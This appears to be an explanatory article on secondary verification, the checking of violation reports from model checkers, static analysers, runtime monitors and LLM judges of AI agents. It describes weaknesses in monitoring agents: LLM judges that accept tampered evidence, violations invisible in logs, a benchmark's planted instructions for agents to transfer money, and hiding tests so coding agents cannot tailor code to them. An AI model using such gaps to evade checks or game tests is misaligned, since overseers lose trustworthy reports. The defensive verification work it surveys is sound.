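# Secondary verification: checking whether a reported violation is genuine

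## What it means to check a reported violation

Secondary verification means checking a report that a system has broken one of its requirements before anyone relies on that report. The report comes from a primary verifier, which compares the system with the requirement and can be a program, a language model or a person. Primary verifiers can miss violations or report ones that do not exist. The secondary verifier must determine whether a reported violation is genuine and, if it is not, where the mistake lies.

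False reports of violations can outnumber genuine ones. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether a flight-booking agent had followed four of its rules. The model flagged 77% of the cases as violations, but the two people who labelled the same cases agreed that there was a violation in only 20%.

### What a verdict depends on

Verifiers work in very different ways. A model checker goes through every state that a mathematical model of the system can reach. A static analyser examines source code without running it, while a test suite runs the code and compares the results with expected ones. An LLM judge is a large language model that checks an output or a log of actions against the text of a rule.

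Verifiers have much the same interface. In *Verification Artifacts in Cooperative Verification*, Beyer and Wehrheim (2019) describe it for software. The verifier takes a program p and a specification φ and returns TRUE (p satisfies φ), FALSE (it does not) or UNKNOWN. It may also return a witness, which is evidence that another party can check. A violation report is the answer FALSE with any evidence that comes with it.

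A verifier's FALSE result always depends on the formula as well as the system, because someone must first translate the requirement into a form the verifier can use. Lewis, Comella-Dorda and colleagues (2001), in *Model-Based Verification*, a set of guidelines for engineers who use model checkers, give the example of a screen saver that must never be displayed at the same time as a critical alarm. The engineer writes this as AG !(screen_saver_active ∧ critical_alarm), which means that in no reachable state are both true. If the formula is wrong, the result applies to a different requirement from the one the engineer meant to check.

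The verdict also rests on assumptions, for instance about which inputs can arrive and what other programs do in the meantime, and on a model of the system, which may differ from the system in use. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show how large this difference can be for neural networks. Verifiers analyse a theoretical network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its numbers, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common double-precision format, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. They built networks whose behaviour changes with such details of the deployment, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. They focus on violations that verifiers miss, but presumably a violation in the theoretical network also need not occur in the deployed one.

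### Why a cautious verifier raises false alarms

Two properties of verifiers, soundness and completeness, explain many false alarms. Szász and colleagues call a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. A sound verifier therefore never passes a system that breaks the requirement, and a complete one always passes a system that meets it.

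Methods that are both sound and complete can take impractically long on large neural networks, because the exact problem is NP-complete for common network types. Many tools therefore keep soundness and give up completeness. They over-approximate, computing a set of behaviours that certainly includes everything the system can do and probably includes some things it cannot.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes the scheme for neural networks. Let f(y) be a score that is zero or more when the output y meets the requirement. The verifier builds a region Ω that encloses all outputs the network can produce, and computes the lowest score in it, p = min f(y) over all y in Ω. If p is zero or more, every real output meets the requirement, because Ω contains them all. If p is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the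 point with the lowest score may be a real output or may lie in a part of Ω that the network never reaches.

A verifier's computed range can include values that the program never produces. For example, suppose a program computes y = x − x for some x between 0 and 1, and y must stay above −0.5. The true answer is always 0. Interval arithmetic, a fast method that tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity, subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 1] and gets [−1, 1], because it ignores the fact that both terms are the same x. The proof fails because −1 is below −0.5, even though no run of the program breaks the requirement.

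The same applies to states as to numbers. Lewis and colleagues describe a model of a traffic light with two states, red and go, and a loop from go back to go. A modeller can get such a loop by merging green and amber, for example. The light is required to keep returning to red. The model checker finds a run that goes from red to go and stays there, which is a spurious counterexample because the real light never does this.

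After a failed proof, a neural network verifier can return "unknown", but a static analyser typically prints a warning, and so reports a violation when it has only failed to find a proof. These warnings would be more acceptable if they came with full coverage, but they often don't. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), static analysers also miss many real bugs, and false alarms are a major reason developers ignore the tools or stop using them.

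The meaning of "false positive" depends on what counts as a positive. *FAME* (2026) describes soundness as "no false positives", which is correct for a tool that certifies, since its positive result is a proven property. For people who receive alarms, a positive is a reported violation, so the same soundness means no false negatives. It is safer to use "false alarm" for a reported violation that is not genuine and "false dismissal" for a genuine violation that the second check rejects.

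### The five results of a second check

A violation is genuine when the requirement covered the case, the evidence is sound and the system did what the report describes. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, requires servers to sanitise their tools' output. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) found that the protocol's reference software did no sanitising.

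A rule is not applicable when, read with its conditions and exceptions, it does not cover the flagged case. One rule in the study by Mishra and colleagues requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it books, holds, changes or cancels anything. The judge kept reporting breaches of this rule, although the agent did little except search for flights. These reports could also be called verifier errors, but a separate "not applicable" label is useful because checking the rule's condition can settle such a case before anyone examines the rest of the evidence.

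Some violations occur only under wrong or missing assumptions. Lewis and colleagues mention counterexamples in which one of several parallel processes never runs because the model checker lacks the assumption that the scheduler gives each process a turn. Spurious counterexamples from a model that is too coarse, as in the traffic light example, also fall into this category.

A verifier error is a fault in the tool, the test, the judge's prompt, or the formula meant to express the requirement. *FVDebug* (2025) describes an industrial chip design where the test environment produced a counterexample because it added up the tokens in four queues but left out another path by which tokens were entering the design.

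A reported violation stays undecided when the available evidence doesn't show whether it is genuine. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a study in which two experts examined 50 static-analysis warnings from real projects, confirmed 43 as false positives and could not label the other 7.

The possible verdicts must include "undecided" because dismissing a report takes more proof than confirming it. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), one feasible execution that triggers the error confirms a bug, while filtering out the warning amounts to asserting that no feasible execution does. A reviewer who tries for an afternoon to trigger the error and fails has therefore neither confirmed the bug nor ruled it out.

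Each result gives the work to different people.

| Result | Who has to act | What they correct |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine violation | The system's developers | The system |
| Rule not applicable | Whoever set up the check, or the rule's authors if the text omits an exception | The condition that triggers the rule |
| Violation only under wrong or missing assumptions | The modeller, with someone who knows the real environment | The assumption or the model, once they have shown what holds in real use |
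| Error of the verifier | The verifier's maintainers | The tool, test, prompt or formula |
| Undecided | Whoever can supply more evidence or clarify the requirement | The gap in the evidence or the wording; the report stays open |

The requirement itself can also be wrong, but the table has no separate row for this. If a formula or test misstates a good requirement, the error is in the verifier. If the requirement is stated faithfully but is itself wrong, the violation is still genuine because the system did break the requirement. The requirement's owners may then decide to change the text instead of the system.

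Whether a reported violation is genuine can depend on what the person checking it takes as correct. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) reports on assertions, machine-checkable statements about a circuit, that a language model wrote from hardware documentation. Of the 167 assertions that reached formal verification, 86 were false positives. In three of the four designs, the false positives faithfully expressed a documented requirement that the reference circuit does not implement. They count as false positives because the study took the reference circuit as correct. An engineer who took the documentation as binding would call the same reports genuine.

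Existing schemes classify reported violations somewhat differently. Lewis and colleagues list three causes of a counterexample: an error in the formal claim, an error in the model, and a potential defect in the system. They note that these can occur together, and advise ruling out the claim and the model before suspecting the system. Zheng and Zhang use five labels for agent protocols. Three of them separate findings by whether the specification is too weak, the implementation deviates from it, or both. Their "Model-Fail", an artefact of an unsupported assumption in the formal model, corresponds to a violation under wrong assumptions. Their "Ambiguity-Fail" covers documents that are unclear about what the system should do, which leaves the report undecided until someone clarifies them.

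### Two tasks that resemble it

Chien, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit-Based Program Verification*, point out that users who receive only a verdict have to trust the verifier. They define witness validation as checking the witness instead of repeating the verification. This can take much less work. For example, *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), an exchange format for verification tasks, requires a counterexample to fix every open choice along a single path through the program. The validator only has to execute that path and see whether the violation appears, whereas the original verifier had to search for it.

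Running the same tool again with the same requirement and assumptions will tend to return the same false alarm, so a repeated alarm is weak evidence that the violation is genuine. If a different tool returns TRUE, the two verdicts conflict and nothing shows which is wrong. In the scheme that Beyer and Wehrheim describe, a second analyser uses the witness to verify the program again, and agreement between the two results counts as confirmation. This guards against a bug in one tool but not against a faulty specification, since both analysers use the same specification.

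The other task is to search for violations that the primary verifier missed. It starts from a pass, whereas secondary verification starts from a reported failure. Even perfect checking of reports cannot reveal missed violations, because no report of them exists, so finding them takes different experiments. One benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) consisted entirely of problems with a violation, some of them hard to find by design, so any verifier that reported "no violation" probably had a bug. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, similarly tested LLM judges by inserting faults into correct agent runs and counting how many the judge caught.

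### Where the practice comes from

No single literature covers secondary verification. Its parts grew up in at least three fields, under different names.

In model checking, this check is usually called counterexample validation or witness validation. An old concern is that an error found by a model checker may come from an inaccurate abstraction of the system, as Merz warns in a textbook chapter on the method. The annual competitions for software verification and hardware model checking now both require verifiers to produce witnesses and then validate them, as Chien and colleagues note.

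People who work on static analysis call this kind of check alarm triage, or finding "actionable" warnings. *How to Find Actionable Static Analysis Warnings* (2022) explains that the term "false alarm" covers both spurious warnings caused by over-approximation and warnings that developers do not act on. A second check should keep these separate, because a developer who ignores a warning has not shown that it is wrong. This literature has also focused more on sorting warnings than on explaining them. *Quieting the Static* (2023) cites a mapping of 64 papers in which 34% sorted warnings into true and false positives and 20% studied the causes of false positives. Language models now do some of the sorting, and *Trusting the Tool* describes industrial pipelines in which a language model classifies the analyser's alarms.

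The newest strand concerns language models as judges. In meta-verification, one model checks whether the faults that another model reports exist. A more common term is meta-evaluation. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset built around judges' critiques of single steps in an agent's work, uses the term in its subtitle. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses it for comparing judges by their scores on shared benchmarks. Such a score describes a judge's average performance over many cases, so checking a particular report still requires examining it.

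## What a violation report must contain

If a report contains only the answer FALSE, a second checker has nothing to examine. A certifying algorithm returns a proof with its answer, and checking the proof takes much less work than finding the answer.

Suppose a program decides whether a group of people can be split into two teams so that nobody shares a team with someone they have quarrelled with. If the answer is yes, the program also returns the teams, and anyone can check the list of quarrels to confirm that each one is between people on different teams. If the answer is no, it returns a ring with an odd number of people, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. The teams would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of people. Neither check requires knowing how the program works.

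Chien and colleagues call their verifier, CPV, certifying in this sense. CPV translates C programs into circuits and uses hardware model checkers to search the circuits for violations. A counterexample for a circuit means little to the person who wrote the C code, so CPV translates it back into a witness for the original program. Witnesses also help settle disagreements between tools. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the organisers began to require a witness for each counterexample for this reason.

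### How a validator uses a violation witness

A violation witness describes how a program breaks its specification. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the verifier of that name, the tool's witnesses contain the values of variables, the sequence of statements and, for multithreaded programs, the order in which the threads ran.

A small example shows what a validator does with this. *Software Verification with CPACHECKER 3.0* (Baier, Beyer and colleagues, 2024), a guide to the verifier CPAchecker, gives a C program that reads two non-negative numbers, n and x, and sets y = n − x. As long as x is larger than y, the program subtracts 1 from x and adds 1 to y. After each pass, it triggers an error if x is smaller than y. With the inputs n = 3 and x = 2, y starts at 1. After one pass x is 1 and y is 2, so the program reaches the error.

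A witness may be partial, for example giving only x = 2. The validator then explores the program much as a verifier would, but drops every path on which x starts at another value. It still has to find n. If y starts at 0, the loop stops with x and y both at 1 and no error occurs. If y starts at 2 or more, the loop never begins. That leaves y = 1, so the validator finds n = 3 and confirms the violation.

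*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes how the annual Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) checks the witness submitted with a reported violation. The organisers first check that the witness is in a supported format, has valid syntax and is of the right type for the verdict. They then run validators on it. A validator returns FALSE to confirm a violation witness and TRUE to refute it, or it may fail to reach a result. The verifier needs only one confirmation to get its point.

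Refuting a witness doesn't show that the program is free of the error. If a witness for the example program fixed x at 0, a validator would refute it because the loop would never begin, but the error would still be reachable with other inputs.

Validation is meant to be fast, and the competition enforces this with time limits. A validator gets 90 seconds of processor time for a violation witness, while a verifier gets 15 minutes for the original task. Across the 2026 competition, verification runs averaged more than four minutes and validation runs about ten seconds. Part of that gap comes from the shorter limits, and the validation average also includes witnesses for correct programs.

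One category of the competition counts only violation reports. These are the results of its three best verifiers:

| Verifier | Violations with a confirmed witness | Violations with an unconfirmed witness | Unconfirmed share | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbiotic | 7,378 | 52 | 0.7% | 2 |
| CPAchecker | 7,668 | 454 | 5.6% | 4 |
| UAutomizer | 4,864 | 569 | 10.5% | 7 |

The unconfirmed reports in this table are all correct according to the benchmark's expected answers, but no validator confirmed the evidence for them. Treating every unconfirmed witness as a false alarm would have dismissed 1,075 genuine violations to remove at most 13 false ones. The ratio will be less extreme elsewhere, because the table covers the winners of a contest that gives 1 point for a confirmed violation and deducts 16 for a false alarm. Even so, a failed validation should normally leave a report undecided.

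Validators make mistakes too. For violation witnesses in the newer formats, the top-ranked validator, Witch, solved 19,229 tasks, but rejected 24 valid witnesses and confirmed no invalid ones. CPAchecker, which also works as a validator, solved 23,916 tasks, but rejected 131 valid witnesses and confirmed 8 invalid ones.

The figures are less reliable than they look, though, because apart from some handcrafted cases, nobody knows independently whether a witness is correct. The organisers count a witness as correct if at least two validators reached a result and at least 75% of those validators confirmed it. If enough validators made the same mistake, it would count as the right answer, and a validator that got it right would receive the penalty.

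### Counterexamples that leave nothing to search for

A partial witness is easier for the verifier to produce, but it leaves some of the search to the validator, which may run out of time. The validator may also find a different violation from the one the verifier found. The counterexamples of *SV-LIB 1.0* avoid both problems because they are fully specified, so an interpreter can run them without searching.

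The format's specification illustrates this with a procedure that adds two whole numbers, x and y, by moving one unit at a time from y to x. The loop should stop when y reaches 0, but in the faulty version it runs once more. The counterexample names the procedure, sets both inputs to 1 and identifies the broken requirement, that the result equals the sum of the inputs. An interpreter runs the loop twice and gets 3 instead of 2. The counterexample leaves out the initial values of the procedure's internal variables because the program overwrites them before reading them.

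The format also covers counterexamples that an interpreter cannot follow. If a step is impossible, for instance because it selects the fourth of three branches, the validator should support its rejection with a witness of its own that points to the step. The format has no way to do this for every bad counterexample, and a badly formed one could still send an interpreter into an endless loop.

Running the program cannot confirm every kind of violation. If the requirement is that the program eventually stops, no finite run can prove that it never does. The witness therefore contains a finite run that leads into a loop and a condition that holds on every pass, and a solver has to check that the condition keeps the program in the loop.

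Some counterexamples show a flaw in a proof rather than in the program. To prove a program correct, a verifier often needs an invariant, a statement that is true at every pass of a loop. An invariant can be true but too weak for the proof. A counterexample for the adding procedure shows this by jumping to a state with x = 3 and y = −1, which satisfies the invariant but never occurs when the program runs. SV-LIB marks the jump with the keyword "leap", which indicates to a second checker that the program itself may be correct.

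### What to record for an AI system

An AI agent's behaviour can vary in more ways than a typical C program's, because it depends on random sampling, tool outputs and retrieved documents. A report about an agent must specify the sampling results, outputs and documents that affected the violation.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes that a verifier of software written by coding agents return the sequence of inputs, the observed behaviour and the guarantee that this behaviour breaks. In its example, a payment service must never create a second transaction when a payment is retried. The counterexample is a payment request, a timeout and a retry, after which the database contains two transactions.

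That is close to the minimum for a failure that someone can reproduce at will. A second check on an agent's conduct also has to consider whether the verifier was wrong, which takes more information:

| Item | What to record | Why the second check needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and version | The exact text or formula that was in force when the system acted | The rule may have changed since, or the formula may misstate it |
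| Offending step | The position in the log of the action or output at fault | Without it the checker has to search the log and may find something else |
| Inputs | The user's messages, retrieved documents and tool replies, in order | They show what the system knew when it acted |
| Observed behaviour | The output or tool call word for word, apart from the verifier's reading of it | A summary may already contain the verifier's mistake |
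| State at the time | Relevant files, database records and permissions | The same action can be allowed in one state and forbidden in another |
| Tool version | The version of the verifier, with its model, prompt and settings, and the version of the system it checked | A fault in the verifier may exist in only one version |
| Assumptions | What the verifier took as given, and what it did not check | They show where a spurious counterexample could come from |

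Requiring a report to name the offending step can expose some false alarms by itself. If the judge of the flight-booking agent had been required to name the booking or change that lacked a confirmation, it would presumably have found none in many of the cases it reported.

A model's name may not be enough to identify its version. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents for radiology departments, identifies the models run on the researchers' own computers by a code computed from each model file. For the commercial model GPT-6.1-Sol, it could give only an undated name, and the provider could change the model behind that name. A second checker who queried the same name a month later might be testing a different model.

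Assumptions are easy to leave out because the verifier often sets them by default. CPAchecker assumes a 32-bit computer unless the user selects a 64-bit one, which changes the largest number some variables can hold. A reported overflow may therefore be impossible on the machine that runs the program. If the code of an outside function is missing, CPAchecker allows for behaviour that the real function doesn't have, and Baier and colleagues warn that this can cause false alarms.

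The report should also state what the verifier did not check. Sion and April include this in their design, and the unchecked cases in their payment example include retries that reach several copies of the service at once. They would also hide the verifier's tests from the agent that wrote the code, so that it cannot tailor the code to them. The second checker, however, should see the tests, because one of them may be wrong.

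### Checking where the evidence comes from

A report can contain every item in the table and still rest on a reading from the wrong machine or from before the last repair. Some software tools guard against the simplest form of this error. According to the tool catalogue of SoSy-Lab, a research group at LMU Munich, the verifier AdaptiveSV gives a definite verdict only when it has a fresh witness whose metadata match the input program. Checking the content of the witness is a separate step.

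*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) presents EvidenceNet, a more thorough system for computer networks that AI agents configure. It tests claims of success to decide whether the agents may declare a task complete. Claims of violation need the same checks, because a reading taken before a repair could just as easily support a report that the fault is still there.

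In EvidenceNet, a trusted program called the broker creates every record from a query the system has carried out, and the agents cannot write or edit records. Each record contains the requester, collector, router, command, full output and time of collection. It also contains a hash of the output, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text.

To check that a record is authentic, EvidenceNet compares it and its hash with what the broker issued. To check that it is about the right object, it compares the router and the command with a list drawn up for the task. To check that it is current, it uses a counter that goes up with every successful configuration command and rejects any record with an older number. This last check is stricter than necessary, since a change to one router also invalidates unrelated readings from the others. It can also miss changes, because commands entered outside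 the system do not increase the counter.

The researchers tested these rules on dossiers, each holding the records for one decision. In 27 of them, the records came from the wrong router, had been swapped for others or were out of date. A baseline that judged only the visible content accepted all 27, while the fixed rules rejected them all and accepted nine unaltered dossiers. The experiment shows that the rules work as designed, but the dossiers came from only three runs, so it provides little evidence of how common such faults are.

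None of this establishes that the source's report is true. The researchers assume honest routers and an uncompromised broker. They point out that a digital signature can show who issued a record and that nobody has changed it since, but a compromised router can sign a false reading. They recommend independent observations for critical properties.

### When the evidence looks right

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether language models notice faulty evidence that the fixed rules let through. They took six clean dossiers and made four altered versions of each, 24 in all. One version contained an outdated snapshot, another attributed output to a command that was not on the list, a third included a later observation that contradicted an earlier one, and the fourth presented a monitoring summary as raw device output. All the defects were visible in the text.

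Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, read every dossier three times, in random order and without labels. Both accepted all six clean dossiers and all 24 altered ones every time, so a model's consistent answers did not show that it had checked the evidence properly. A narrow rule-based checker, which the researchers had finalized before the test, accepted the six clean dossiers and rejected all 24 altered ones.

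The comparison is biased towards the rules, because the researchers wrote the checker for these four kinds of defect and it recognises no others. The test also covered only two models, and stronger ones might do better. The result is still a good reason to write a rule for any defect that someone can define precisely, whatever else a model or a person checks afterwards.

The radiology study applied similar checks to the agents' own work. Six agents wrote summaries, drafts and status updates from synthetic patient records, and in many cases one outside document contained a misleading statement. Eleven rules checked each entry before it was saved. They checked, for example, whether the cited sources existed and were current, and whether the records documented the status or communication that the agent claimed. They also rejected any status claim that no rule covered.

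In one case, a CT scan had shown a blood clot in the lungs, and nobody had yet told the responsible doctors. The agent recorded this correctly but added that another finding, from a chest X-ray the previous day, had been "communicated in person". The X-ray report did mention a communication, but it was by telephone and about a different examination. A rule therefore blocked the entry, and the agent removed the statement. Otherwise, a reader might have thought that the doctors already knew about the CT results.

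Across all agents, Eminovic and colleagues found a high-severity error in 19.4% of runs without the rules and 16.7% with them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 6.1 percentage points to a rise of 0.5, so the rules alone may have had no effect. Adding a language model that compared each entry with the sources lowered the rate further, to 13.2%, and the interval for this further fall excludes zero. This model helped, unlike the two in the network study, but it had a different task, which included judging whether an entry stated a possible finding as definite.

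Each block is in effect a violation report, but between 64% and 68% of the blocked actions would not have caused a violation. The agents could revise a blocked entry, and the researchers detected no drop in the number of tasks completed successfully. But a person reviewing every block would have spent most of the time on false alarms.

Checking that a cited source exists also does not catch errors taken from real documents, and refining the check would not change that. In the cases with misleading information, 58% of the erroneous statements cited the document containing that information. The agents had read a real document and relied on it, so those citations would have passed the check.

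## Checking that the rule applied to the case

Accurate evidence shows what a system did, but the same act can be a violation in one situation and allowed in another. Most rules have the form "if condition C holds and no exception E holds, then P is required", even if the text leaves some of this out. A system breaks such a rule only if C holds, E does not hold, and P is not met.

One rule requires the flight-booking agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. Suppose the airline adds an exception for rebookings after it cancels a flight.

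| C: the agent changes a booking | E: the airline had cancelled the flight | P: the customer confirmed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Violation |
| Yes | Yes | No | No violation |
| No | No | No | No violation |
| No | Yes | No | No violation |
| Yes | Unknown | No | Undecided |
| Yes or no | Yes or no | Yes | No violation |

P is false in five of the six rows, but only one of those five is a violation. A checker who finds no confirmation in the log has therefore answered only a third of the question. An unknown fact matters only if all the other facts point to a violation.

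A second checker can work through five questions:

1. Scope: does the rule cover this system, this kind of action and the people or data involved?
2. Conditions: had the event that triggers the rule happened by the time of the flagged step?
3. Exceptions: does an exception apply, including any in a separate document?
4. Authorisation: did someone with the power to permit this exact action do so beforehand?
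5. Version: was this the wording in force when the system acted?

Authorisation is a kind of exception, but it needs its own question because it depends on who gave it and for what. If the wording came from the wrong version of the rule, the checker has to start again with the right one.

### Contracts between a component and its environment

Engineers who assemble systems from separately built parts use a precise version of the conditional rule, called an assume-guarantee contract. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, define it as a pair (A, G), where A is the component's assumptions about its inputs and G is what it guarantees about its outputs when those assumptions hold. A component implements the contract if its behaviour satisfies A → G. According to *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023), it must do so in every environment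 that meets the assumptions. A single run can therefore show a violation if the assumptions held during that run.

Narter and colleagues illustrate this with an emergency-braking system. A supervisor program receives the distance to the nearest obstacle and two signals, "urgent" and "warning". It assumes that the urgent signal is on whenever the obstacle is within 10 metres. It guarantees to order a stop when the urgent signal is on and to order the car to move when both signals are off.

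Suppose a log shows an obstacle at 8 metres and an order to keep moving. If the urgent signal was on, the supervisor broke its guarantee. If both signals were off, the assumption was false and the supervisor did what it guarantees for those signals. The report against the supervisor then gets the result "rule not applicable", and the fault lies with whichever component should have turned the signal on. The car as a whole may still have broken a safety requirement, so someone should open a new report against that component.

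*Conditions of contracts for separating responsibilities in heterogeneous systems* (Westman and Nyberg, 2017) treats contracts as a way to divide responsibility. In its main scenario, a client outsources the development of a component. The supplier is responsible for meeting the guarantee, and the client for ensuring that the assumptions hold.

The usual test for whether a component satisfies a contract is A ∩ M ⊆ G, where M is the set of behaviours the component allows. Every behaviour that fits both the assumptions A and the component must also fit the guarantee G. Westman and Nyberg point out that a component incompatible with its own assumptions passes this test automatically, because A ∩ M is empty. They therefore add the condition A ∩ G ⊆ M, which requires the component to allow every behaviour that fits both the assumptions and the guarantee.

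This suggests that the second checker should ask who made the assumption false. Missing approvals should not exempt an agent from a rule if the agent switched off the service that records them.

The wording of an assumption can also decide the verdict. The braking supervisor guarantees that the car will keep getting chances to move. The case study that Narter and colleagues adapted assumed only that the urgent and warning signals would each turn off again and again. Traffic that alternated forever between urgent and warning would satisfy this assumption but keep the car standing, so the supervisor would violate a guarantee it could not keep. Narter and colleagues instead assume that both signals will repeatedly be off at the same time. Under their wording, the same traffic breaks the assumption and the supervisor is not at fault.

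This method depends on someone having written the assumptions down. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical equipment. It found that authors rarely state assumptions in a precise, testable form, and that assumptions about sensing and perception are often underspecified. A second checker will often have to ask the designers what they assumed.

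### Monitors that report a broken assumption

In runtime verification, a program called a monitor follows a system's execution and raises an alarm when the system breaks a requirement. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) explain that a monitor may reach an inconclusive verdict because it can observe only part of what happens.

The monitor may need an assumption to interpret what it observes. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2019) mentions an embedded system whose start-up is visible only through a light, which should blink and then become steady within a certain time. A monitor watching the light can infer a failed start-up only by assuming that the light works. If the light is broken, the monitor could report a failure that never happened.

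Their monitors take the assumption as a separate input. Let K be the assumed model of the system, φ the property to check and μ the observations so far. The monitor computes which runs are possible under K and consistent with μ.

| Runs that fit both K and μ | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At least one, and all of them satisfy φ | Satisfied |
| At least one, and all of them break φ | Violated |
| Some satisfy φ and others break it | Unknown |
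| None | Out of model |

"Out of model" means that the observations contradict the assumption. In *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024) extend the method to properties with deadlines and note that someone has to refine the assumption when observations contradict it.

A violation report can be genuine even if the monitor later switches to "out of model". In an example from the 2019 paper, the property is that an event p never occurs, and the assumption is that p occurs at most once. After the first p, the monitor reports a violation. After the second, it switches to "out of model", although p has now violated the property twice.

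An example from the 2024 paper shows that a monitor can report "out of model" whether or not the system broke the property. The property requires event a to occur within the first 10 units of time and event b not to occur within the first 20. The assumption rules out b for 10 units after every a. Suppose a occurs at times 5 and 15. At time 15 the monitor can report that the system satisfies the property, because the assumption excludes b until time 25. If b then occurs at time 18, the system has broken the property and the earlier verdict was wrong, but if b occurs at time 22 instead, the system has met the property. The monitor reports "out of model" in both cases, so a second checker has to drop the assumption and test the property against the observations alone.

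### Permission that the verifier cannot read

Many rules for AI agents depend on whether the user gave permission, and users often give it in ordinary conversation, where a rule-based verifier cannot read it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) proposes that companies offering AI agents promise that their agents will follow certain rules, and deposit money to back the promise. If a user claims that an agent broke a rule, a verifier runs a fixed program over the log of the agent's tool calls, and the user receives a payment if the program finds a violation. The paper reports that the main cause of false alarms in this system was permission given in conversation, which the verifier could not read.

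Hua and colleagues tested the verifier on agent runs from three benchmarks. It reported a violation in 22 of the 298 runs that had none according to the reference labels. In 15 of the 22, the user had authorised the recipient only in free text, so the recipient was not on the verifier's allowlist. Ambiguous policy caused the other seven.

In one of the 15, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address. The allowlist was drawn from structured data, such as existing records, so it didn't include the address, which appeared only in the user's message. The verifier therefore flagged an email that the user had explicitly requested.

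Checks on payments can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a rule allows an agent to pay only accounts on a list, unless the user has authorised the payment. A user writes, "Please send Maria 80 euros for the concert tickets", and gives her account number, which is not on the list. The agent pays, and the verifier reports a violation even though the user authorised the payment.

| Question | What the second checker finds |
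|---|---|
| Scope | The rule covers payments made with the banking tool, and this was one |
| Conditions | The tool's reply shows that the payment went through |
| Exceptions | The only exception in the rule is for authorised payments |
| Authorisation | The account holder asked for the payment beforehand, and the account and amount match the request |
| Version | The rule was in force at the time, and the user had not withdrawn the request |

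The result is "rule not applicable". Whoever set up the check should correct it, for example by recording the user's approval where the verifier can read it.

The verifier must check that the permission came from the user. One of the three benchmarks, AgentDojo, tests agents against instructions that an attacker has planted in the material they read, including instructions to transfer money. A verifier that accepted any account mentioned in the log would also accept the attacker's account.

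The permission must also match the action. Where an agent does record approvals, Hua and colleagues require the approval to precede the call and to match its session, action, tool and inputs. Permission to send Alice one message does not cover a changed message or another recipient. Permission given in free text is seldom that exact. If Maria's friend had not mentioned an amount, for example, it would be harder to confirm that the payment of 80 euros was permitted.

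Each flagged action needs its own check. Two of the 15 runs with a free-text authorisation also contained a real error. In one, the agent sent money to "UNKNOWN_IBAN", a placeholder for an account number. A checker who dismissed everything reported about that run after finding the user's authorisation would have missed this unauthorised payment.

Hua and colleagues recommend that agents record approvals as structured data. They added more detailed records to two of the three benchmarks. For customer-service agents, these included the user's approval of the exact tool call. Across all three benchmarks, the verifier then found at least one violation in 79.8% of the runs that contained any, up from 63.6%. The number of runs with false alarms rose from 20 to 22. But all 15 free-text cases came from AgentDojo, where the researchers did not try the new records, so the experiment doesn't show how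 many of those false alarms better records would prevent.

The same change shows why the version of a rule matters. The researchers revised three sentences of the customer-service policy to tell the agents about the new tools. They then labelled the new runs against the revised text, because the agents in those runs had never received the old version.

### When the log leaves out the deciding fact

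A genuine violation can also look harmless in a log. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to share everything in the onboarding folder with a new engineer, David Liu. The folder contains a handbook, a set-up guide and a "Team Reference Sheet", and the agent shares all three. The reference sheet is a headcount-planning document that the personnel department had put there temporarily, and only that department and management may see it.

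Wu and Gong call a violation policy-invisible if the user asked for the action, the action fits the conversation, and the tools' replies contain none of the information needed to recognise that it breaks a rule. A second checker who read only the log would see an explicit request and three ordinary file names, and would probably dismiss the report.

The user's permission also carries less weight here than in the email case. People can decide who receives their own hotel details, but an employee cannot waive a restriction their employer has placed on a document. The checker has to establish whether the user was entitled to give permission, which may require knowing the document's access rules and the recipient's role. Even identifying the recipient can be difficult. Wu and Gong's benchmark, for example, has three contacts called John Chen: a current outside lawyer, a former one and an internal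 manager.

One test of how much the visible text reveals used a deliberately simple filter that looked for sums of money and words such as "salary". When the filter flagged a violation, it was right 96% of the time, but it found only 40% of the violations. A more capable reader might find more, but could not identify an access restriction that appears nowhere in the text.

Wu and Gong also built a checker called Sentinel, which uses a model of the organisation's people, documents and access rules. It judged 93% of the runs correctly, with five false alarms and 37 missed violations. The conditions were favourable because the researchers had put every relevant fact into the model. In a separate test, they removed half of the model's people and documents at random, and average recall fell from 100% to 52% while false alarms stayed at zero. A checker with incomplete records can therefore look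 reliable to anyone who counts only its false alarms.

Sentinel's rules can return "holds", "violated" or "indeterminate". The last corresponds to an undecided report, and Sentinel then asks for clarification.

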